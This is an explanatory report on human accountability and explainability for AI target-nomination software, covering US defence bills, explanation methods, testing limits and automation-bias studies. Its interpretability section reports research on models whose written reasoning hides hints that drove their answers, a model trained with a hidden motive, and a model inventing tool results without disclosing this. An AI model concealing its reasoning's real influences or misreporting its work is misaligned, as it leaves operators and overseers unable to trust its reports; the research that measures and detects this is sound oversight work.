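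The same chapter suggests that AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate what the military has collected. This could catch errors like the garage, for instance if a public map shows a bus company at the site of a suspected depot. It could also falsely reassure the officer. If one model nominates the building because of a phone record, and another confirms it from a database containing the same record, the officer sees two agreeing results that rest on one piece of evidence.

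A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, while the chapter describes the future, so both can be true. Outsiders cannot compare the wording because the document, though unclassified, has not been released. The latest public edition is from 2018.

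### What Congress has proposed

The most detailed American requirements are in draft laws. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, reported as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, this involves supervision by human operators, means of intervening in or ending an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of target selection data and logic. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and a repository would collect failures and near misses.

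The bill also has sections on the sourcing of AI outputs and on a "functional bill of materials" for AI. The sourcing rules could matter more to an operator than the language about responsibility if they led vendors to show the source and age of each piece of evidence. Another section would have the Pentagon give weight to auditability when it buys AI, which addresses the problem of suppliers that keep their models closed.

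The committee based its text partly on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's bill would give operators "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" to understand and control the system. It would separately require records of the decision logic for later review. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the committee draft includes the decision logic only in the records and gives the people in control monitoring data. If the summary is exact, the committee dropped the requirement to give operators information about the decision logic.

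Monitoring data might show the lieutenant that the software is running normally, that its data feeds are connected and that it has nominated 40 buildings since midnight. Decision logic would show that one of those buildings scored 91 because of a phone. Even Kelly's requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a vendor with an opaque model could argue that it can practicably do very little to meet it.

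Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) links accountability and explanation most closely. For every engagement or class of engagements, the defence secretary would have to identify a "designated commander" who is accountable "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". The bill would also require technologies and data sources to be "explainable to the greatest extent possible" by cleared personnel. It expressly covers weapon systems whose AI recommends or prioritises targets.

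A less prominent clause in Schiff's bill comes closer than any other official text to what the lieutenant needs. It would require that operators receive feedback, in real time or close to it, on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". A warning that the main input was five weeks old would meet this requirement. An engineer could provide such a warning without making the network interpretable, because the date of a phone record is a fact about the data. But Schiff introduced the bill separately, and the committee based its own draft mainly on other senators' work.

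The House of Representatives passed a more modest bill, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force, as Basumallik and colleagues report. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Britain already names responsible officers for its military AI.

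The AI provisions in the 2027 defence authorization bill were not law in November 2026, when senators last discussed the bill's prospects. A Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's version failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's draft, because the full Senate had passed nothing. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorization bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Negotiators can drop or rewrite any of the AI provisions before then. The bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

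### What accountability language usually produces

The table sets out which of the four demands each text makes, with the wording shortened.

| Text | Explain to the user | Record for the investigator | Test before use | Allow intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | "Appropriate understanding" for "relevant personnel" | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Yes | Disengage or deactivate |
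| NATO principles, 2021 | "Appropriately understandable" | Review methods, sources and procedures | Yes | Disengage or deactivate |
| China's position paper, 2021 | No | No | Safety assessment | Suspend at any time |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Understandable interface; staff able to explain | Auditable technology and data sources | Yes | Activate and deactivate |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Training on capabilities and limits | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Yes | Disengage or deactivate |
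| White House memorandum, 2026 | Training only | Not specified | Yes | Monitor and correct |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Monitoring data | Target selection data and logic | Yes | Intervene, terminate, manual control |
| Schiff's bill, 2026 | Understandable interface; feedback on data quality | Target data, logic and operators' actions | Yes | Terminate and disable |

Every text calls for some form of testing and some way to intervene, and most call for records. The principles and declarations from 2020 to 2023 mainly require documents about how a system was built. Only the congressional drafts require a record of how a particular target was selected, which is the record an investigator would want after the garage strike.

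Most of the texts require explanations for the user only in a weakened form. Drafters add "appropriate" or "as far as practicable", or they require that unspecified "relevant personnel" understand the system. Where a text addresses accountability directly, it usually requires a named human, a chain of command and a way to stop the system, and the more detailed bills also require a log. Duties to explain tend to appear under a different heading, such as traceability or transparency.

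Drafters of accountability rules require a stop control because holding a person responsible looks arbitrary unless that person could have stopped the system. They also require records, since an inquiry cannot proceed without evidence. An explanation mainly helps the officer avoid a mistake, while the drafters are thinking about what happens after one.

Officers who fear an inquiry have an interest in being warned beforehand, but the rules meant to hold them accountable mostly help the people who will judge them. This is a problem for the incentive claim. A log can even support an officer's plea of ignorance if it shows that the screen displayed only "91". A military that required records but neglected explanations could therefore give users of opaque software strong evidence that they could not have known about an error.

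### How far anyone can enforce the rules

Most of these texts are not enforceable in court. The Political Declaration is expressly not legally binding, the UN guiding principles are political commitments, and NATO's principles depend on its members to apply them. The relatives of the nine mechanics could not sue under any of them, or under the presidential memorandum, which states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

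The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and exceptions can last no longer than a year. This sanction would threaten a supplier that reserved the power to switch off its model in wartime, but not one whose model cannot explain its outputs, because the policies do not require explanations.

Directive 3000.09 binds officials through the chain of command, but the deputy defence secretary can waive its senior review of autonomous weapons for urgent military need. Under the defence law for fiscal 2026, the department must send Congress an unclassified notice of any waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons and the expected length. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department does not have to report when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

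What happens to the 2027 bill matters because a statute would be harder to avoid. The department's Barrier Removal Board could waive an explanation feature required only by a policy or a programme's specifications, but not one that Congress had written into law. However, the committee draft leaves unclear whether the directive's own waivers would still apply.

The fiscal 2026 law could give the 2020 principles practical effect. In it, Congress requires a standard framework for assessing the performance, documentation, testing and ethical compliance of the department's AI models, but sets no minimum standard that a system must meet. The framework applies to major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year; Maven has about 100 times that many. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028. Given the department's 30-day target for new models, the results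 may describe models that units have already replaced.

Kelly's bill has the strongest enforcement provision in the recent proposals. The department could not field an autonomous weapon capable of working without human supervision unless the director of operational testing certified that it allowed for ultimate human responsibility and met reliability standards. The weapon would have to be retested after significant software updates. Refusing a certificate would stop a weapon before it harmed anyone. But the rule would not apply to software that recommends targets to a person. It would also depend on an office whose budget, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

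The four kinds of requirement also differ in how easily an inspector can check them. A tester can check intervention by pressing the stop button and seeing whether the system stops. An auditor can open a log and see whether the entries are there. It is also easy to confirm that test reports exist, though judging whether the test conditions were realistic takes more work. A requirement that operators "understand" a system has no such obvious check, and a vendor can always claim to meet it by pointing to a panel of reasons on the screen.

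Officials could make the requirement measurable. They might show trained operators 200 nominations, 20 of them wrong, and count how many errors they reject with and without the explanation. The vendor would meet the requirement if operators caught, for example, 15 errors with the explanation and 6 without it, and rejected no more of the correct nominations. If they caught 6 either way, the vendor would fail, however clear the panel looked. Kelly's bill comes closest to this, as it would require the testing director to publish benchmarks for "human-machine team performance" in autonomous weapons within 18 months of becoming law.

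## What explanation methods can tell an operator

A vendor that had to pass such a test would need to decide what to show the lieutenant. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, describes a common distinction between global explanations, which cover how a whole model behaves, and local explanations, which account for a single result. The lieutenant looking at the bus garage needs a local explanation, which engineers can produce in several ways.

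| Method | What it takes in | What the lieutenant might see |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A short list of facts with fixed weights | "Roof heat 3, heavy vehicles 4, phone 2: total 9 out of 10" |
| Feature attribution | The score, recomputed with inputs removed | "Phone record +0.5, roof heat +0.2" |
| Image heat map | The score, recomputed with parts of the image hidden | The garage roof coloured red |
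| Counterfactual | The score, recomputed after one change | "Without the phone record: 58" |
| Calibrated confidence | Past scores, and how often they were right | "Right in 7 of 10 similar cases" |
| Links to sources | The files behind the nomination | The phone sighting, with its date and place |
| Stated reasoning | Text that a language model writes | A paragraph on why the building looks like a depot |

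### Models simple enough to read

An engineer can build a model that people can follow directly, so they don't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent it. With a points table, for example, an officer can see at once how the total would change if one entry were wrong.

Some weapons are already this simple. Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, gives the examples of missiles that home in on radar emissions and ship-defence guns that judge a threat mainly by its speed and heading.

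Targeting software is harder to simplify because it works from imagery, intercepted speech and phone data. A points table might have an entry for "heavy vehicles at night", but an opaque vision model will usually have counted the vehicles. The lieutenant can then check that the points were added correctly, but not that the vehicles were counted correctly. A model simple enough to read may also be less accurate than an opaque one.

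### Dividing up a score

Engineers can estimate how much each input contributed to an opaque model's score. A common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among people who worked together. Here the inputs take the place of the people.

Suppose a system scores a building 0.1 with no information about heat or vehicles, 0.4 with a heat signature alone, 0.3 with convoy movement alone and 0.9 with both. The method adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one raises the score, and averages each input's increases.

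| Order | Heat signature adds | Convoy movement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Convoy first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Engineers like the method because the two credits add up to 0.8, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. However, the numbers are easy to misread. Without the heat signature, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.3, but a lieutenant who sees "heat signature 0.45" may conclude that it would fall only to 0.45. Heat alone adds 0.3 and the convoy alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.3 of the rise comes from having both together, and the method splits it equally between them.

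Now suppose the software also holds an eight-year-old site record listing the building as an army depot. The army has since sold the building to a bus company. If engineers left the record in place for all four calculations, it gets no credit and does not appear on the screen, even though it may be why the heat and trucks looked so suspicious.

Engineers could treat the record as a third input. If the score without the record is 0.05 with no other information, 0.1 with either the heat or the convoy, and 0.2 with both, the same averaging gives the record about 0.33, the heat 0.28 and the convoy 0.23. The record then matters most, which the original attribution did not show at all.

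Even this fuller attribution cannot show that the record is out of date. The 0.33 measures how strongly the record affected the score, and would be the same if the record were accurate and a week old. Officials named outdated intelligence as one cause of the Minab school strike, and no attribution method would show an operator that kind of error unless the screen also gave the record's date.

Twenty inputs have over a million combinations, so software normally tries a sample of them and estimates the credits. Engineers also have to decide what "without the heat signature" means. They might replace the signature with the average roof temperature in the city or in the whole country, and the credits will differ depending on which they choose.

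### Heat maps

For images, a heat map colours the areas that most affected the result. One method hides random patches of the picture thousands of times and records which hidden patches lower the score.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example in which a submarine's software cannot classify a boat as civilian or military. The software assigns 28 per cent to "training ship", which the paper treats as civilian, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". The officer opens a heat map, sees that the military score comes from something at the bow, zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The vessel is a fishing boat, and the submarine dives to avoid a collision.

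The heat map in this example works about as well as a heat map can. It drew the officer's attention to a small object, and the officer knew what it was. But the example is an illustration by a company that sells such systems, using a picture chosen for the purpose, and no officers took part in a trial.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's output, but not how the model used them. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a model was given a photograph of a dog. The heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked much the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would have found it convincing. In the garage case, red colouring over the roof could mean that the model had responded to the building's shape, its temperature or a shadow, and the lieutenant would have no way to tell which.

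### Counterfactuals and confidence

A counterfactual is often more useful to someone who has to make a decision. If the screen shows that the score would drop from 91 to 58 without the phone record, the lieutenant knows that the nomination depends on that record and can check it first.

The weakness is that a model has countless counterfactuals and somebody has to choose which to display. "The score would be 40 if the building were in another district" may be true but gives the lieutenant nothing to check. The obvious remedy is to let operators remove an input themselves and rerun the calculation, but Zhang and colleagues report that most explanation screens are still static. A counterfactual also cannot establish whether there are rockets in the building, because it describes only how the model would behave.

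Confidence scores can warn operators that a model's classification may be unreliable. In another scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, software guarding a camp detects a group of people with high confidence but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", and a somewhat lower score to "digging". The scores do not settle what the group is doing, but the visible uncertainty gives the officer a reason to turn a camera on them, which shows children at play.

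An operator can rely on confidence scores only if they are calibrated, meaning that results scored at 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. Even then, the scores can be too high for some locations. Suppose testers check 1,000 nominations scored at 90 per cent. Half are in open country, where 98 per cent are correct, and half are in industrial districts, where 82 per cent are correct. In total, 900 are correct, so the score is calibrated overall. But a lieutenant working in an industrial district faces an error rate of 18 per cent, almost twice the 10 per cent that the score implies.

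### Links to the evidence

Links to source intelligence let the officer examine the evidence directly, such as the date of the phone sighting, without relying on an explanation of the model's output. They fit the legal duty to verify the target because they give information about the building.

But a link proves only that a document was available to the model, not that the model used it or read it sensibly. This matters more as language models are used to weigh reports against each other. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how such models choose between sources. They responded to whether a source sounded methodical, but gave practically the same weight to sources with impossible statistics as to those with valid ones. Four models did no better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Such a system might therefore miss impossible numbers in an intelligence summary written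 in the right official style. An officer with the link could catch the mistake, given enough time and access to the file, but some files will be too secret for a lieutenant to open.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Language models can also give reasons in ordinary prose, much like those an officer would get from an analyst. This is becoming relevant to targeting. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. The tests included locating people from fragments of information.

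Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer, an operator could read it much as a commander listens to a sergeant's reasoning. Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a misleading hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. In 55.4 per cent of these, words associated with the hint appeared in the preliminary reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. They appeared in both places in 32.4 per cent of cases and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The omission rate was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B but 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

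Where models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Models that followed the professor mentioned the professor in both places 59 per cent of the time. When they followed information they should not have had, they usually mentioned it only in the preliminary reasoning.

Young counted keywords, which is a crude measure because a model may use the word "pattern" without acknowledging the planted pattern, or may acknowledge a hint in different words. Young also notes that the choice of scoring method can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Even so, the gap between reasoning and answer is too large to ignore. A targeting screen that showed only the final justification could leave out the influence that mattered most, but the full reasoning often runs to thousands of words, too many for an operator to read in a minute or two.

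Reading a model's full reasoning might not be enough to show an operator which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured which steps in a model's mathematical reasoning affected its final answer. They stopped the model after each step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model considered whether it had made an error had no effect on how often it did so. A later step with almost the same wording raised the rate from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best score the data allowed.

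A model may write some of its reasoning after its answer is practically settled. When Du and colleagues switched on the longer reasoning mode in a small model, the share of responses that were likely to be correct before the first step, and stayed that way, rose from 24 to 61 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that in general-purpose frontier models, fewer than 18 per cent of the written steps were necessary for the answer. The share was much higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics, at 54 per cent.

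*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a model's written reasoning can reflect a hint's influence even when it doesn't name the hint. Its analysis found that the written reasoning did affect the answer in such cases. Other researchers have found that stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. This may apply to piecing together a courier's movements from a dozen reports, but probably not to labelling a single photograph.

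The lieutenant can also use the text without assuming that it reports what raised the score. If the model writes that three trucks arrived at 02:10, the lieutenant can check the footage, and the claim is worth checking even if the trucks didn't affect the score. But if the old site record raised the score and the text omits it, the lieutenant will have checked the trucks and missed the error.

### Reading a model's internals

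Researchers can try to read the numbers inside a model, called activations, instead of relying on what the model writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

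Anthropic tested the method on a model that its researchers had given a hidden motive. Investigators using the method found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for those with other tools. That is a clear advance, but the investigators still missed the motive in most attempts. The descriptions also sometimes include invented details, and each activation takes hundreds of words to describe.

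By November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had reduced the number of false claims the method produced, as reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They added a short training stage in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. In one test, they gave a small model clerical jobs that a broken tool made impossible, and selected cases in which it invented a result without disclosing this. Descriptions of its activations could contain phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as fake. A similar check might one day catch a targeting assistant that reports consulting a no-strike list it never opened, but the results of this test varied a great deal between training runs.

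The method has made less progress on the question the lieutenant most needs answered, which is what factor changed the model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

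*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result with three tools that read a model's internals. None of them was better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the input would alter the model's behaviour. The tools usually picked up both the feature and the behaviour, but when a feature drove a behaviour, the descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a description can do that without giving the reason for the answer.

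For now these tools suit an auditor who has weeks to work and access to the model's internals. An operator who wants to know whether the phone record was decisive can find out more quickly and reliably by deleting the record and running the system again.

### The case for tested reliability

Since all these methods can mislead, perhaps militaries should spend their effort on testing instead. Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design systems and find faults in them. Users need to know when a system will work and when it won't, and they can learn this without knowing why.

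His argument is strongest for autonomous weapons. Nobody is there to read an explanation while such a weapon operates. An explanation given in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might meet a target, and no commander could use a list that long.

When a person does review each decision, Wood argues, a short explanation will leave out the subtle factors that cause errors, while a full one will take too long to read and may require an engineer's training. He also worries that explanations will become a "check box" for permissible use, so that a military feels safe giving a system to people who hardly know it. In his view, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner because of too much confidence in their system, a poor interface and bad communication with other units, rather than because the system was opaque. An explanation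 feature would not have removed any of those causes.

Wood's dilemma is less severe for planned strikes on buildings. It also applies more to explanations of the model than to a date on a phone record, which an operator can read in a second without engineering training.

A simpler model may make more errors, but it is harder to hold users to account for the errors of an unexplainable one (Asser Institute, *New publication*, 2024). *Performance or Explainability?* (Kwik and van Engers, 2023) concludes that the law of armed conflict sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance should come first once a system meets both.

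No treaty sets a numerical value for either minimum. Suppose an opaque system gets 60 of every 1,000 nominations wrong, a readable one gets 120 wrong, and both meet the legal minimums. Under Kwik and van Engers's rule, the military should buy the opaque system. But if the readable system's explanations let officers catch 70 of its errors, only 50 wrong targets get through. If officers also catch just 10 of the opaque system's errors, the same number get through with either system. The sensible comparison is therefore between officers using each system, and its result depends on whether explanations improve people's decisions, which is far from certain.

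In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues against relying on performance. He says commanders cannot verify a target if they don't know what information led to the nomination and how the system weighed it. He accepts that AI may be good at telling military objects from civilian ones, but doubts that it can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He notes that Germany has said "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

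Testers can check whether a building was a depot and mark the software right or wrong, but they have no agreed way to judge whether destroying it was worth nine lives. If software recommends an attack as proportionate, a commander therefore cannot defend the attack by citing an accuracy rate, and needs to know the reasons for the recommendation.

### When test results do not carry over

Even for plain questions of fact, a test measures performance under the conditions of the test. Stories of Purpose's *AI in the battlefield* notes that performance can change with updates, retraining and new conditions. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, lists performance metrics, training and data among the things that depend on context. In war, the context changes for three common reasons.

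Software's flags can become less reliable in a new area even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose that software correctly flags 90 per cent of depots and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other buildings. If half the buildings in the test are depots, 90 per cent of the flagged buildings will be depots. The unit then moves to a town with 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are depots. The software flags 45 of the depots and 95 other buildings, so only 32 per cent of the flagged buildings are depots. The share falls because depots are rarer in the town. Different architecture or climate could lower it further.

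An explanation can help an officer judge a score when the enemy has changed its behaviour since the software was tested. Suppose the software was right 94 per cent of the time in March. By May the enemy has noticed that buildings with night-time truck traffic get bombed, so it moves its rockets by car and sends empty trucks to warehouses. The test results still reflect the enemy's behaviour in March. An officer who has heard about the decoys can discount the score if the screen attributes it to trucks, but has no reason to if the screen shows only 94 per cent.

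HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB trained their ship classifier on the 20 most common classes in a naval database, and whaling boats seem not to have been among them. Testers cannot measure performance on targets they didn't think to include, and they may have very few examples of the rare targets they do include. A perfect score on 20 test examples does not rule out a true error rate of 14 per cent, because a system with that error rate would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

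Wood accepts that training cannot cover every scenario in every kind of weather, but argues that people can still learn to predict how a system will behave. Learning to do so requires experience of the relevant conditions, and nobody has that experience when a town or a deception is new.

Explanations don't guarantee that the system is right either, since a heat map can look as convincing for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one. They help when they reveal a fact that the operator can judge with knowledge the testers lacked, such as the submarine officer's knowledge of harpoons, or what a lieutenant knows about the buses from having driven past the garage.

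### Learning a system as a handler learns a dog

Wood (2026) develops his alternative to explanation more fully in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He proposes that soldiers treat opaque systems much as military dog handlers treat their dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but a good handler knows when the dog will obey, when it will be distracted and when it must stay on the leash.

In his earlier article, Wood illustrates the idea with his dog, Buddy, who sniffs in six distinct ways. One means that Buddy is looking for food, and another that he has found some and hopes to reach it first. Wood can tell them apart, but written instructions would not help a stranger much, because the sniffing is faster when there is food and a stranger would not know what "faster" is relative to.

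Under the humans-as-handlers approach, a soldier works with the same system throughout its life:

- During training, handlers learn what data the system uses and what mistakes it makes. They also try to trick or break it, so that they discover its limits at first hand.
- In the field, handlers judge whether the system suits the situation and stop a strike if it does not. They know to be wary whenever the surroundings are new.
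- After a mission, handlers help engineers find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

Handlers are responsible for what the system does, as a dog's handler is responsible for a bite. This is fairer than holding the lieutenant at the console responsible, because a handler has had the chance to learn the system and has the authority to hold it back. Wood thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but could also dull the handler's instincts by giving false reassurance.

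Wood points out where the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake usually belongs to one dog in one situation, but a software error may be a sign of a much wider fault, which can appear on many networked machines at once. The causes also differ, since dogs err because of fear or excitement and software errs because of bad code, jamming or training data that an enemy has poisoned. Soldiers may also become attached to their machines. One reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

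The approach suits a drone crew better than a targeting cell. A handler who tells a dog to search a room finds out within minutes whether the dog was right. But a lieutenant who approves a building as a target may never learn what was inside, and people cannot develop sound instincts about a system if they rarely see the results. The Maven Smart System also has too many users for most of them to take part in training its models.

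Frequent updates are perhaps the greatest difficulty. A dog that was nervous around tractors last month will probably still be nervous around them today, but a handler's experience with an AI model may become worthless or even harmful when the vendor replaces that model. The Department of War's 30-day target for new models leaves handlers little time to learn how any of them behaves. For Wood's approach to work, handlers would need time to practice with each new version before they were held accountable for it, and the right to keep using the old one until then.

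## How accountable people behave when a machine advises them

Wood's handlers learn when to doubt a system by working with it for a long time. According to the incentive claim, a lieutenant who expects to answer for a bombed garage will check the score more carefully, even if the software is new to the unit. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1990s, mostly in flight simulators. Accountability made people more careful in some experiments, but the participants had reliable instruments to check and little to lose.

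### Accountability in a simulated cockpit

An experiment without any accountability suggests how large the problem is. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to act, and knew that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

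People with such an aid can make omission errors, where they overlook something because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, where they follow the aid when it is wrong. The aid failed to announce six events. The students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that conflicted with the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and only one student followed none.

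These students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid. An airline could therefore sensibly buy such an aid, even though its users would do worse than people without it in the cases where it failed, which in a targeting cell would include the bus garage.

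To test whether accountability reduces omission and commission errors, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) required people in simulated flights to justify their strategies and results (Cummings, 2006, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*). People who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds and did better at the task as a whole.

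This experiment gives the most direct support for the idea that accountable people check a machine more carefully. But a student in a simulator can check a gauge in a second, while a lieutenant may have to wait an hour for fresh imagery. The students also answered only to an experimenter, who could not end their careers.

Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised airliners fly scenarios in which they could make the same two errors. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also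 linked the benefit to people who saw themselves as accountable.

The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking instruments by comparing pilots with one another after the experiment. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may do both. The instruction to pilots probably added little because they already answer for their passengers' lives and usually share their fate. Similarly, another rule declaring officers accountable may not change what they do at the console if they already feel responsible for a strike, and it may not make them feel responsible if they don't.

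Few researchers have followed up these studies. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability among people who work with automation.

### Answering for the process or for the result

An officer may have to justify how he or she reached a decision, which is process accountability, or be judged by superiors on whether it turned out well, which is outcome accountability. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) applies this distinction to intelligence analysts, whose managers can look at their reasoning or at whether they were right. The Kunduz investigators judged process when they looked for broken rules, whereas a navy judges the outcome when it relieves a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground.

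The benefits of process accountability depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several clues. They judged better under process accountability than under outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. The study's explanation is that having to justify their reasoning makes people better at working out what each clue is worth, which is little help when the clues have to be read together.

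Identifying a target requires judging clues both separately and together. An old phone record is less reliable regardless of the other evidence, so a lieutenant who has to justify each step should be more likely to notice its age. Heat from a roof and trucks at night may each be innocent but look suspicious in combination. Requiring a written reason for each clue may not help the lieutenant judge them together.

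The two kinds of accountability also encourage different mistakes. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes how people can stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them when conditions keep changing. A lieutenant who has to show that the unit followed its checklist may approve the garage because every box is ticked, despite having seen buses there. If only results count, the same lieutenant may skip a check that has found nothing for weeks.

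Judging officers by results also requires knowing the results, which a targeting cell often cannot find out. The errors that are discovered will mostly be those that killed enough people to attract attention.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Even when the result is known, people may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video-game players commanded an aircraft carrier group. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to send to attack. The player had 30 seconds to divide five aircraft between the two jobs. Each game lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a score, and each player played six games that counted.

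The score depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, which the defence adviser did not recommend. But after a bad game, many players kept defending the same way and delayed their attack instead. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players misjudged which decision, and which adviser's recommendations, had caused the failure.

They inferred this from how play changed between games, so some players may have had other reasons for holding back their attack. They suggest that players simply associated losing with too little defence and kept aircraft in reserve. The sample was small, and nobody had to justify a decision. Still, these players had only two advisers and learned the score within minutes, whereas a targeting unit may use dozens of applications and learn about an error weeks later.

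A frightened unit may therefore become more careful about the wrong thing. After the garage strike, officers might stop trusting the image-analysis model but keep relying on the old phone records that had raised the score. A log of what each tool contributed would help prevent this if someone shared it with the unit as well as the investigators.

### Cadets and the general public

The best evidence on how future officers treat AI advice comes from an aircraft-recognition task that researchers first gave to the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could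 change their own.

People's willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI increased, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they judge it more carefully as they learn more.

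These figures combine switches to right and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, even from a machine of unknown quality.

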